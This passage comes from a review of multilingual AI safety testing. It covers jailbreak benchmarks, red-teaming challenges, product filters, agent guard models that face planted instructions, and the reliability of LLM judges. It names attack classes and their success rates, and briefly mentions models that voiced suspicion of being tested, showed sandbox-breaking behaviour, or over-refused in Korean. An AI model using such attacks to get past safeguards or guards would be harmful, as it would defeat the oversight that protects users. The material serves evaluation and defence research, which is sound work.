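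The average gains are weaker evidence, because success in English rose by 15 points with no translation to correct. Live testers could also change their approach when a model resisted. The gap with English grew from 27 to 30 points in isiXhosa and from 24 to 26 in isiZulu, though native speakers should have narrowed it if bad translation were the whole problem. The models' weak grasp of both languages may explain much of the remaining gap. Sending the corrected translations by script would show how much the wording alone contributes.

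Two other features of the design affect the comparison. The scripted averages appear to cover all seven models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the lowest rate in four of the five languages but was not in the live test. The original conversations had all succeeded in English, which gave English an advantage.

### A joint test by government institutes

By June 2025, government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and six other jurisdictions had tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Vij and colleagues report that the institutes produced over 6,000 translated prompts and had native speakers check them. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. Human annotators in each language judged a response acceptable if it was both safe and relevant.

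On average, 85.1% of responses were acceptable for one model and 73.7% for the other. The report doesn't identify which was which. Results in other languages were mostly slightly worse than in English and stayed within about 10 to 15% of it. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest, with only about half of responses acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one of the models. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language on one model and 14 points below it on the other.

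The institutes also compared the human labels with those of an LLM judge. The two disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, they disagreed on no more than 5%. The most common reason was that the judge often accepted responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information.

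In Japanese and Telugu, the disagreements were at least as large as the typical gap between a language and English, so the judge alone could have hidden such a gap or created a false one. But the figures can't be used to rank languages by how hard they are to judge, because jailbreaks caused the most disagreements in every other language where the institutes tested them, and the Cantonese set had no jailbreaks.

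The reported results come from a single run per language, although repeated runs in English and Japanese gave consistent results. Most languages had few annotators and little cross-checking, so differences between panels could explain some of the differences between languages, as in Ford and colleagues' comparison of English and Mexican Spanish. When annotators reviewed cases where an English response and its counterpart had different labels, they attributed over 80% to real differences in content. The jailbreak results are also weaker because the institutes put the system's instructions and the attack into one message, which left the model with less information about which to obey.

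### Three kinds of prompt compared

In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) compared translated, adapted and locally written prompts in English and seven African languages. They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, an English collection, and had native speakers correct machine translations of them. They then made a second version of each request with African places, institutions and names. People in Nigeria wrote another 343 prompts in English about local problems, and native speakers translated these and adapted them to each language's region.

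An LLM judge, GPT-4.1, labelled each response "jailbroken" (harmful help), "refused" or "deflected" (neither, usually because the model had misunderstood). Averaged over nine models, the results were:

| Prompts | Language | Jailbroken | Refused | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | English original | 6% | 92% | 2% |
| | Six African languages | 15% | 75% | 10% |
| Adapted | English | 17% | 76% | 7% |
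| | Six African languages | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Locally written | English | 22% | 70% | 8% |
| | Six African languages | 20% | 57% | 23% |

(The averages leave out isiXhosa, which has no results for one of the models.)

Adaptation nearly tripled attack success in English, which means much of its effect doesn't depend on understanding an African language. Translating the locally written prompts didn't raise attack success, because deflections replaced some of the refusals.

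The local setting may not be the only reason the adapted prompts worked better, because adaptation sometimes made a request milder. One original prompt was a request for a guide to cheating in online exams. The adapted version was a question about what tactics schools use to cheat in Uganda's national exams, which a journalist might also ask. Akinode and colleagues also removed the locally written prompts that GPT-5.2 easily refused. This filtering would probably have made the remaining prompts look stronger than the unfiltered translations, whatever their setting.

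Native speakers also labelled responses to 50 prompts from five models in six languages, with three people voting on each response. The results for three of the languages were:

| | Swahili | Igbo | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken | 29% | 22% | 22% |
| Refused | 62% | 27% | 15% |
| Deflected | 9% | 51% | 63% |
| Jailbroken, as a share of responses that were not deflected | 32% | 45% | 59% |

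The lower attack success in Igbo and Amharic is another case of safety-by-failure, and newer models may lose this protection. By the judge's labels, deflections in Amharic on the locally written prompts fell from 50% with Grok-3 to 27% with Grok-4.3, while attack success rose from 13% to 18%.

When Akinode and colleagues mixed English into the locally written prompts, the models deflected fewer of them. Attack success didn't consistently rise, though, because the models sometimes refused a request when they understood more of it.

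The LLM judge was least reliable where comprehension was worst. GPT-4.1 agreed with the native speakers' majority label for 80% of responses in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic. Two newer judges, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Opus 5, reached 63% and 60% in Amharic.

Anyanwu and colleagues had native speakers score the models' comprehension separately from harm. The annotators judged that Aya 101, a model trained on 101 languages, had understood 28% of the Yoruba prompts. Some models refused none of the Yoruba prompts, while the most cautious model refused 69% of the English ones. The low refusal rates in Yoruba were mainly due to models not understanding the prompts.

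### What adaptation changes in Korean

A test can change a prompt's country and its language separately. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) did this with 670 prompts about national security and public safety. Each prompt had four versions: an American setting in English, the same setting in Korean, a Korean setting in English and a Korean setting in Korean. In one example, a Korean military test site replaced an American one. Another 565 prompts had no particular setting and needed only translation. Native Korean speakers translated the prompts and adapted the settings without AI tools.

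Each prompt came with up to seven yes-or-no questions about harmful content in the response. A panel of three LLM judges answered them, and their answers produced a risk score from 0 to 100, with more serious content weighted more heavily. Across 14 models, using Korean lowered the score by an average of 10 points, and using a Korean setting lowered it by 4. Even in English, the Korean setting lowered the score for all 14 models.

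Akinode and colleagues found the opposite, and Lee and colleagues name two other Korean benchmarks, CAGE and KSAFE-MM, in which adapted prompts were more effective. Part of the explanation is that expert testers had refined the English prompts against mainly American models, using role-play, emotional appeals and other jailbreak tactics. Translation or a change of setting could easily spoil such carefully tuned wording.

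Lee and colleagues tested this by removing the tactics and leaving only a short, plain request:

| Effect of using Korean | With jailbreak tactics | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models | Risk score 4.0 points lower | Compliance 4.5 points lower |
| Open models | Risk score 13.7 points lower | Compliance 6.0 points higher |

The open models seemed safer in Korean than in English without jailbreak tactics, but were less safe in Korean with them. Atil and colleagues found a similar reversal for Llama 3.1 8B in Bengali. The closed models were safer in Korean with or without the tactics, which suggests that they are more cautious in Korean in general. Refusals of harmless requests were also more common in Korean, in some cases about twice as common as in English.

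The effects of setting and language were not always additive. For two Korean-built models, K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, switching the language to Korean lowered the risk score by 7 to 8 points less when the setting was already Korean. None of the other 12 models showed a significant interaction of this kind after correction for multiple comparisons. Whether cultural adaptation raises or lowers the risk score therefore depends on the model, the attack and how much of the prompt the adapter rewrites.

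### Open challenges

Public challenges bring in far more native speakers than most experiments can, and they let people invent their own attacks. In 2024, IMDA ran one in Singapore with 54 participants from nine Asian countries, followed by an online round with 308 people. Participants looked for cultural bias in four models, in English and in regional languages. IMDA told them to behave like ordinary users, so the challenge tested for everyday failures more than for jailbreaks.

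Participants flagged answers they considered biased, and annotators then accepted or rejected each flag. At the event in Singapore, annotators accepted 49.2% of the flags in English and 67.2% in regional languages. These percentages measure how often annotators agreed with participants. They are not attack success rates, because the total excludes answers that nobody flagged. Staff affiliated with IMDA graded the English answers and a speaker from each country graded the others, so stricter grading in English could explain some of the difference.

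The raw counts are also hard to compare. Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the accepted answers, but participants may have been more inventive in their own language. The scoring system also affected which answers were collected, because participants earned more points for getting a biased answer in fewer messages and bonuses for finding several examples of the same kind of bias.

The second challenge, in January 2026, had a more objective measure of success. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), more than 80 people from 14 countries tried to make simulated apps reveal a secret code. Each person had seven puzzles in English and the same seven in a regional language. IMDA calculated the success rates from all attempts:

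| Class of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the intent through wording or choice of language | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Changing how the text breaks into tokens | 21.6% | 52.5% |
| Appealing to authority or social customs | 37.6% | 26.3% |
| Presenting the request as part of another task | 46.3% | 47.3% |

Attacks on tokens improved the most outside English, while appeals to authority or custom worked less well there than in English. But participants chose which attack to try and when to give up, so the attempts in one language may have been cleverer or more persistent than those in the other. The puzzles were also the same in both languages, so what people learned in the first half could help them in the second.

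In IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), one participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to get a code from an app in English, but a simple question in Khmer worked at once. If the participant tried English first, familiarity with the app may explain part of the difference. A fairer test would have half of the participants start in English and the other half in Khmer, with the same time limit for each language.

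The largest collection by native speakers comes from a competition on the African data-science platform Zindi, supported by the GSMA, an association of mobile network operators. Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026) asked participants to design attacks and submit them with the model's responses. GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* reports that 320 people submitted more than 42,000 attacks, which an evaluation for quality, reproducibility and diversity reduced to 4,216 tests. Because the evaluation selected attacks for their usefulness as tests, the share it kept doesn't measure how often models fail.

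According to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*, the published material contains no scores for any model. About 1,400 of the tests (33.4%) are in Swahili and about 135 (3.2%) are in Akan. These shares probably reflect who took part more than where models are weakest. Developers can run the tests on several models and compare the results within each language. Comparing Swahili with Akan would require tests of similar difficulty in both, which a competition can't guarantee when participants choose their own attacks.

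## Tests of released products and their safety filters

Most of the experiments so far sent requests directly to a model, but most people use a product built around a model, such as ChatGPT. These products may also transcribe speech, extract text from files, add instructions and block some requests or answers. Any of these steps can work better in one language than in another, so a product can be much safer than its model in English but hardly safer in Hausa.

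### What a product adds to its model

OpenAI describes three layers of protection in its products: the refusals a model learns in training, classifiers that run alongside the model, and later detection of misuse. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that use the model's internal vectors to detect hacking attempts.

An invented example shows how a filter can create a difference between languages that the model doesn't have. Suppose that a model explains how to open the blue box in 10% of attempts in both English and Hausa, and that the developer built the filter on its answers mainly from English examples:

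| | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers from the model | 10% | 10% |
| Share of those that the filter blocks | 90% | 40% |
| Unsafe answers that reach the user | 1% | 6% |

The model would appear equally safe in both languages if tested alone, but users of the product would get the forbidden answer six times as often in Hausa.

Some products check a request at several points. According to OpenAI's description, ChatGPT Images 2.5 can refuse a request at an early stage. A separate monitoring model then checks the text and images going into the image generator, and later the finished picture. That last check should depend least on language, because a forbidden picture looks much the same whatever language the user typed. It may still miss a picture that is offensive only to people who know the local politics. In a January 2026 report, mixing languages in a request weakened the political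 filters of commercial image generators.

The system prompt, the instructions that a company places before every conversation, also changes how a model behaves. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm and needed improvement in some areas of child safety. It largely fixed these problems by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat website. The next version, Mythos 5.1, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and Anthropic reports that the safety instructions on claude.ai improved these responses too. Other companies that build products on these models write their own system prompts, so their users may not get this protection.

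Sometimes a released product answers a request with a different model from the one being tested. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable, the version open to everyone, has stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable's classifiers block a request, an older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. A tester who sends Fable 5.2 a forbidden biology request may therefore be evaluating Opus 5's response.

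In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with drops of about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. This could mean fewer mistaken blocks or more missed attacks. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, in which case the drop would be an improvement. But the overall figure doesn't show whether mistaken blocks became rarer in every language. A classifier trained on little Swahili could easily still misclassify a harmless biology question as dangerous.

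### What developers report about their own products

Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's 2024 card for GPT-4o is an early example that covers speech. More than a hundred outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, tested the model. The number of languages they spoke does not measure how many attacks they made in each one or how many succeeded. OpenAI also had a synthetic voice read out its written safety prompts and found that the model responded about as safely as it did to text.

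The newest system cards cover more kinds of attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card's sections on resistance to jailbreaks and on safeguards for "realtime" models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has separate sections for image input, jailbreaks, jailbreaks over several turns and prompt injection. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for harmlessness and for prompt injection against agents.

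To interpret such tests for one language, a reader needs to know how many prompts were in that language and how often they succeeded, which an average across languages can hide. If a developer makes 1,000 attempts in English, of which 10 succeed, and 20 in Hausa, of which 6 succeed, the overall attack success rate is 1.6%, but the rate in Hausa is 30%. Even if none of the 20 Hausa attempts had succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

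If a card gives no figure for Hausa, "not reported" is the accurate description unless the developer says it ran no test. The developer may have included Hausa in an average, tested it and left out the result, or published the result in another document. OpenAI, for example, publishes separate cards for some products, and its *Deployment safety* page lists one for ChatGPT Images 2.6.

Readers also need to know whether a score describes the model or the product. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of hacking-related jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and presents this as an improvement in the model's own refusals. In the finished product, classifiers may also stop some of the requests the model doesn't refuse. To know how safe ChatGPT is in Turkish, a reader would need results from Turkish-language tests of the model and classifiers together.

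Even testing a whole product may not predict how it behaves in ordinary use. According to Help Net Security, the outputs of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often included a stated suspicion of being tested than those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

Outside testers can apply the same method to products from several developers. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) covers seven released models, including two image generators. It combines existing benchmarks, known jailbreaks, a multilingual assessment in 18 languages and checks against regulations. It covers more models and languages than the joint exercise by government institutes, which tested two open models in ten languages. But products change quickly. Google has since released Gemini 4, and the results for Gemini 3 Pro may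 not apply to it.

A test that covers both jailbreaks and many languages also needs to try the jailbreaks in those languages, because a jailbreak that fails in English may work in Turkish or Swahili, as Atil and colleagues found with Claude Sonnet 4.

In February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, AI developers voluntarily committed to strengthening evaluation across languages and cultural contexts. A developer could do this without disclosing more, for example by testing fifty languages internally and publishing a single average. Outsiders could check progress more easily if each card listed the languages tested and gave the attack success rate, refusal rate and comprehension failure rate for each language, with the product's filters on and off.

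### Guard models for agents

Monitoring an agent with a guard model is harder than filtering text, because whether an action is safe can depend on what the user asked for. Suppose a user asks an agent to read a supplier's report and then open the red box. The report contains a planted instruction, and the agent tries to open the blue box instead. The guard should block that action, but it may have to compare the action with the user's request to detect the problem, and the request could be in any language.

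In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested whether the language of a request affects a guard's verdict. They took 1,220 recorded steps, 352 of them unsafe, from agents doing banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. Each task began with one of 58 English instructions. They translated only the instruction, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and left the rest of the record unchanged, so the correct verdict was the same in every language.

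A guard's verdict can also vary at random or because of trivial changes to the text. To measure this, Demirkiran and Ernstberger made a placebo version of each instruction that differed from the original only in its spacing. They ran some of the guards three times, and they reworded the English instructions in six ways to see whether new wording had the same effect as a new language.

The 19 guards included general models instructed to act as guards, such as Claude Sonnet 5, and four models built specifically to judge agents. Translation changed verdicts most often for ShieldAgent in Swahili, where 12.1% changed, 10.5 percentage points more than with the placebo. In 39 of 77 combinations of guard and language, the share of harmless actions blocked or the share of unsafe actions caught shifted by a statistically significant amount. If translation had no effect, fewer than eight such shifts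 would be expected by chance.

The shifts went in different directions. For six of the guards, the changes from English, in percentage points, were:

| Guard (billions of parameters) | Harmless actions blocked: German | Harmless actions blocked: Amharic | Unsafe actions caught: German | Unsafe actions caught: Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 (30) | +4.7 | +5.0 | 0.0 | +1.7 |
| Gemma 4 (12) | +0.3 | +2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
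| Nemotron Nano (9) | −0.7 | −1.4 | −3.1 | −7.4 |
| Safiron (8) | +0.5 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −3.1 |
| TS-Guard (7.6) | +3.6 | +1.8 | −2.6 | +0.3 |
| ShieldAgent (7) | −7.6 | −3.8 | −0.9 | +1.7 |

Open guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more harmless actions after translation. Only guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters became significantly worse at catching unsafe actions. In Amharic, Nemotron Nano missed about 26 more of the 352 unsafe actions than it did in English, and Nemotron 3.5 blocked about 43 more of the 868 harmless ones. TS-Guard, though small, also blocked more harmless actions, and Qwen 3.8, despite having 27 billion parameters, blocked slightly fewer in most languages.

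ShieldAgent, whose verdicts changed most, blocked fewer harmless actions after translation in all five languages. A large change in verdicts therefore doesn't mean that a guard became less safe, but users who ask for the same thing in different languages may get different treatment.

The effect was larger in languages with less data. Across nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translation changed more verdicts than the placebo did, by an average of 1.5 percentage points in French, 2.1 in German, 3.1 in Turkish, 4.2 in Swahili and 4.4 in Amharic. Rewording the English instruction had less effect than translating it, so unfamiliar phrasing explains only part of the result. The Swahili and Amharic figures are less certain because the researchers checked those translations by back-translation, whereas a person read all of the German, French and Turkish ones.

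The most capable commercial guards hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 5 had no significant shift in the three languages the researchers tested, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had none in all five. But Gemini also gave the same verdicts in all 3,660 comparisons when the researchers removed the user's request, so its stability doesn't show that it understood the requests in Amharic. It could judge these tasks without the requests, presumably because the rest of the record made the attacks obvious. It could be less reliable when the verdict depends on the request, such as when an agent is about to pay a new supplier and the guard must determine whether the user asked for that payment.

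The experiment may overstate the problem for real users because the agent's recorded reasoning stayed in English. In about 60% of the steps, the agent's recorded work repeated most of the words of the English instruction. In those steps, a guard given the Turkish instruction also received an apparent restatement of it in English, and it may have treated the mismatch as suspicious. In a later analysis by Demirkiran and Ernstberger, the changes beyond the placebo level came in steps where the agent's reasoning restated the request, which fits this explanation. The mismatch would occur with agents that always reason in English but not with agents that reason in the user's language, so developers could test both.

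A few long instructions also caused most of the changed verdicts. TS-Guard blocked 12% of the steps that followed from one instruction before it was translated into Turkish, and 92% afterward. The researchers' margins of error account for several steps coming from the same agent run, but not for many runs starting from the same instruction. The test used only 58 instructions, so another set could give quite different figures for a particular guard, even if the general finding holds.

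### Moderation models in eleven languages

Other guard models judge what people write, and they often have to distinguish messages that use the same words for different purposes. A slur may be an insult in one message and express solidarity in another, when members of the insulted group use it about themselves. In HateCheck, an English test from 2021, four systems correctly recognised only about 18 to 40% of such friendly uses as harmless, but they handled harmless swearing almost perfectly.

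In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open systems on contrasting cases of this kind in eleven languages. The simplest was a keyword list, and the most advanced were two current multilingual guard models. For each language, they measured how often a system scored a randomly chosen harmful message higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where guessing would give 50%. They compared the result with the accuracy of an individual native speaker who had labelled the same cases.

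In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than the native speaker. The comparison slightly favoured the systems, because they were scored on how well they ranked messages, while the person had to make a yes-or-no decision. In practice, a system also needs a threshold above which it blocks a message, and a badly chosen threshold adds mistakes.

More capable systems did better in nine of the eleven languages. In Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, even the best systems remained close to guessing, so the gap between the best and worst languages grew as the systems improved. Both languages are widely spoken, and people commonly type Hindi this way on their phones. One guard model's developers claim that it supports 119 languages, but the claim is little evidence of how well it performs in each.

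A developer can't fix a near-random guard by making it stricter. If harmful and harmless messages get similar scores, a threshold low enough to catch half of the harmful Arabic messages will also block about half of the harmless ones. Raising the threshold blocks fewer harmless messages but lets more harmful ones through. A better guard would have to score the two differently, which probably requires better training data in the language.

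Reporting only one kind of error can make such a guard look good. A guard that can barely process Arabic might flag hardly anything, and so block very few harmless messages. By that measure, Arabic speakers would seem to get the fairest treatment, although the guard would miss most of the abuse aimed at them. Sabadin and colleagues found that the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated when only false alarms are counted. This is the guard-model counterpart of safety-by-failure. In one of the five systems, however, the same language had both the most wrongly flagged messages and the most missed harm.

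Sabadin and colleagues argue that guards should look for harmful behaviour, such as asking a child to keep a secret or demanding payment, because behaviour varies less between languages than vocabulary does. The idea is plausible but untested, since no public test set has suitable examples. The same sentence can also be harmless or dangerous depending on who sends it. "Don't tell your mum" could come from a stranger grooming a child or from an older sister planning a surprise party, and a guard that receives only the message can't distinguish them in any language. Two of the three authors work for Tuteliq, a company that may have an interest in the paper's conclusions.

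## How reliable the measurements are

Suppose a study finds that a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of harmful requests in English and 20% in Hausa. The model may be less safe in Hausa, but the translator may have changed some requests, the model may have misunderstood others, the judge may make more mistakes in Hausa, or the sample may have been too small. Some of these errors make the model look less safe than it is and others make it look safer, but we can't assume that they cancel out.

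### Requests that change in translation

Even well-known test sets contain bad translations. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali to rate the translations in MultiJail. They rated 40 of the 945 translations as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, about 11% in all. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car became one about warming it up. In Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it.

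The judge labelled about 57% of the answers to the Bengali car question unsafe, one of the worst results relative to English in the whole collection. This is surprising because such translation errors make the question less harmful, which would be expected to make models look safer.

Automatic checks catch some of these problems. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* reports 978 failed translations out of 6,820 in the two collections that needed repair. Repeated attempts reduced the failures to four. A tester who silently drops such failures may be left with a milder set of requests, because translation models sometimes refuse harmful text. The format tests also missed some untranslated text, which made up 1.2% of the translations checked in the wider collection.

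The checking model can be wrong too. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to check whether each altered request kept its original intent. It rejected 24 unaltered English requests about copyrighted material. Of the 17 requests about chemical and biological hazards that reached this stage, 14 dropped out, and the checker had often returned no verdict on them. The 190 remaining requests were therefore a different mixture from the original 300, with fewer requests about the most dangerous subjects.

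Automatic translation metrics are a weak substitute for a native speaker's judgment. Zhang and colleagues compared four such metrics with their human ratings and found an average correlation of 0.29 for Bengali, 0.24 for Thai and 0.09 for Chinese, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

### Errors added by speech and images

Converting a request to speech adds another source of error. Ceccatelli and colleagues ran their synthetic recordings through a speech recogniser and measured word error rates from 2.4% in Spanish to 7.2% in French. Those rates include mistakes by both the synthetic voice and the recogniser. The researchers gave no error rate for recordings that mix two languages, where they considered the measure less meaningful.

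A model may understand speech that it transcribes poorly. The open model Voxtral scored only 49% at transcribing German recordings, but when asked to choose a recording's topic from seven options, it was right 74% of the time in German and 73% in English. A tester who checked comprehension by transcription alone would have underestimated how well Voxtral understood German.

Typographic images need a different check, for whether the text was drawn correctly. Arabic letters change shape depending on their neighbours, and Hindi and Bengali letters often combine. Software that handles a script badly may draw the letters separately or in the wrong order, and a missing font can turn them into empty boxes. The model's reply to a damaged image may look just like its reply to a good image in a script it can't read, so Malik and colleagues inspected their images by eye.

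### When the model does not understand

Take an invented test with 100 harmful prompts in each of two languages:

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 10 | 8 |
| Refusals | 85 | 22 |
| Comprehension failures | 5 | 70 |
| Attack success rate | 10% | 8% |
| Unsafe share of the prompts understood | 11% | 27% |

The model understood only 30 prompts in language B, so its low attack success rate there could easily be safety-by-failure.

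The corrected rates in the last row can also mislead, because they cover different sets of prompts. The 30 prompts that the model understood in B are probably the simplest. If those 30 also produced 8 of the 10 unsafe answers in A, the rate on prompts the model understood in both languages would be 27% in each. If they produced only one of the 10, the rates would be 3% in A and 27% in B. The totals in the table fit both cases, so the tester has to compare the languages prompt by prompt.

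Even then, the comparison covers only prompts simple enough for the model to understand in B, an objection that Zhou and colleagues raise to their own correction. Translation affects which requests a model understands, so keeping only those requests changes the population under study. The researchers used the correction only as a secondary check. It kept about 130 of the 190 requests, and the gap in Gemini's refusals for Spanish was no longer statistically significant, even before adjusting for multiple comparisons.

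The corrected rate is also less precise. With 8 unsafe answers out of 30, the true rate could plausibly be between 14% and 44%. The corrected rate also depends heavily on how failures are labelled. If 20 of the 70 comprehension failures in B were really evasive refusals, it would fall from 27% to 16%. The uncorrected rate of 8% is still how often someone who sends these prompts in B today gets an unsafe answer.

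Models can fail to understand requests so often that these failures largely determine a test's result. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, models had to summarise in English the goal of each harmful request. The four smaller open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, identified 99.2% of the goals when the requests were in English but only 10.0% to 48.4% in the four lower-resource languages.

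In the main test, the same four models gave harmful answers 64.3% of the time in English and 52.7% in those languages. Refusals stayed near 25% while failures to produce a usable answer rose from 8.2% to 22.0%, so the models were less capable in those languages but no more cautious.

These figures also show how hard comprehension is to measure. On average, the models gave harmful answers more often than they correctly summarised the request's goal, even in the language where they summarised best. The web page in the main test may have supplied meaning missing from the request, or the models may have understood requests that they couldn't summarise in English. Excluding every request the models couldn't summarise would therefore have removed some real safety failures.

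*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, published in September 2026, shows how a safety test can measure ability instead of safety. It describes a test of Llama 3.1 8B with 100 HarmBench requests in English and five other languages. A quarter of the requests were for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics. The model reproduced English lyrics but couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba, so counting these requests would have given it a better safety score in Yoruba because it knew the language less well. The results exclude these requests.

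That left 50 standard requests and 25 that came with background material. None of the English answers were unsafe, compared with 35 of the 375 answers (9.3%) in the other five languages. A difference this large would be very unlikely to occur by chance if all the answers were independent. But the 375 answers came from the same 75 requests in five languages, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the statistical test suggests.

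The results for single languages are much less certain. In Yoruba, six of the 25 answers to requests with background material were unsafe (24%), and the true rate could plausibly be between 12% and 43%. To check the translations, the author recalculated the rates using only the requests that two translation programs had rendered in roughly similar words. No language's rate changed by more than 2.4 percentage points. The author did no similar check on the judge.

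### Mistakes by LLM judges

Most safe and unsafe labels come from LLM judges, so researchers compare a sample of them with human labels. The simplest measure is the share of responses on which the two agree, but that can look good when nearly all responses are safe. Suppose a judge and a person each call 10 of 100 responses unsafe, and only 6 of those are the same. They agree on 92 responses. Two people who each picked 10 at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

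κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here it is (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Atil and colleagues used a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), which tests persuasive jailbreaks in Indian languages, reports kappa for three languages. Their results and those of Zhang and colleagues were:

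| Language | Zhang and colleagues | Atil and colleagues | *IndicSafeEval* |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 0.86 | – |
| Spanish | – | 0.82 | – |
| German | – | 0.72 | – |
| Italian | 0.82 | – | – |
| Chinese | 0.73 | 0.76 | – |
| Korean | 1.00 | 0.72 | – |
| Arabic | 1.00 | 0.71 | – |
| Turkish | – | 0.71 | – |
| Vietnamese | 0.88 | – | – |
| Thai | 0.80 | – | – |
| Hindi | – | – | 0.84 |
| Marathi | – | – | 0.81 |
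| Bengali | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Telugu | – | 0.72 | – |
| Swahili | 1.00 | – | – |
| Javanese | 0.74 | – | – |

English has the highest agreement in the second column and nearly the highest in the first, but the other languages have no clear order. Korean and Arabic have perfect agreement in one study and ordinary agreement in the other. The studies used different judges and responses, and the figures in the first column are based on only 30 responses per language, so one or two disagreements can change them a lot.

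The perfect scores may also reflect how people read the responses. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers for Chinese, Thai and Bengali but used Google Translate for the six other non-English languages. Agreement averaged 0.75 in the first three languages and 0.91 in the six translated ones. People who read a machine translation may miss the same evasions and half-answers that the judge misses. The samples are too small to settle this, but the perfect score for Swahili is only weak evidence that the judge works well in that language.

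*IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, has a much larger sample (3,000 responses) and a lower average kappa across languages (0.63). Its 18 annotators chose between four labels, including "ambiguous", which leaves more room to disagree than a choice between safe and unsafe. Both Indian studies gave their annotators much the same guidelines as the judge. High agreement therefore shows that the judge applied the rules as a person would, but the rules may still miss local harms.

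Human annotators don't always agree with each other. In the speech test by Ceccatelli and colleagues, two annotators gave the same label to 86.7% of responses, and the judge agreed with them on 85.0%. The annotators disagreed most on mixtures of German and Italian, where the judge also did worst.

LLM judges are generally better at recognising refusals than unsafe help. Zhou and colleagues had people label 185 responses and found that two judges each matched the final human labels on at least 182 for refusal but only 177 or 178 for unsafe help. Most of the errors on unsafe help were harmless responses flagged as unsafe. Each judge made six or seven of these errors and missed one unsafe response.

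The two kinds of mistake affect the attack success rate differently. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation, where the hit rate is the share of unsafe responses that the judge flags and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags:

measured rate = hit rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 5% of requests in both English and Hausa, and the judge flags 90% of the unsafe answers in each language. If the judge also flags 1% of harmless answers in English and 8% in Hausa, the measured rates of unsafe answers will be 5.5% in English and 12.1% in Hausa. The model will appear more than twice as dangerous in Hausa only because the judge flags more harmless answers in that language.

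A judge that is equally accurate on two equally unsafe systems can still make one look safer than the other. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each give unsafe responses half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, yet the measured rates of unsafe responses are 46% and 60%. The judge misses more unsafe responses from the first system and wrongly flags more safe responses from the second.

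If the tester knows both error rates, the formula can be turned around:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

For the Hausa example, this gives (0.121 − 0.08) ÷ (0.90 − 0.08) = 0.05, the correct answer. But estimating the hit rate requires many responses that people have confirmed as unsafe in that language, and a random sample may contain very few. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) recommends validating a judge separately in each language, having people label at least a small sample, reporting statistical confidence, and documenting which population the annotators represent.

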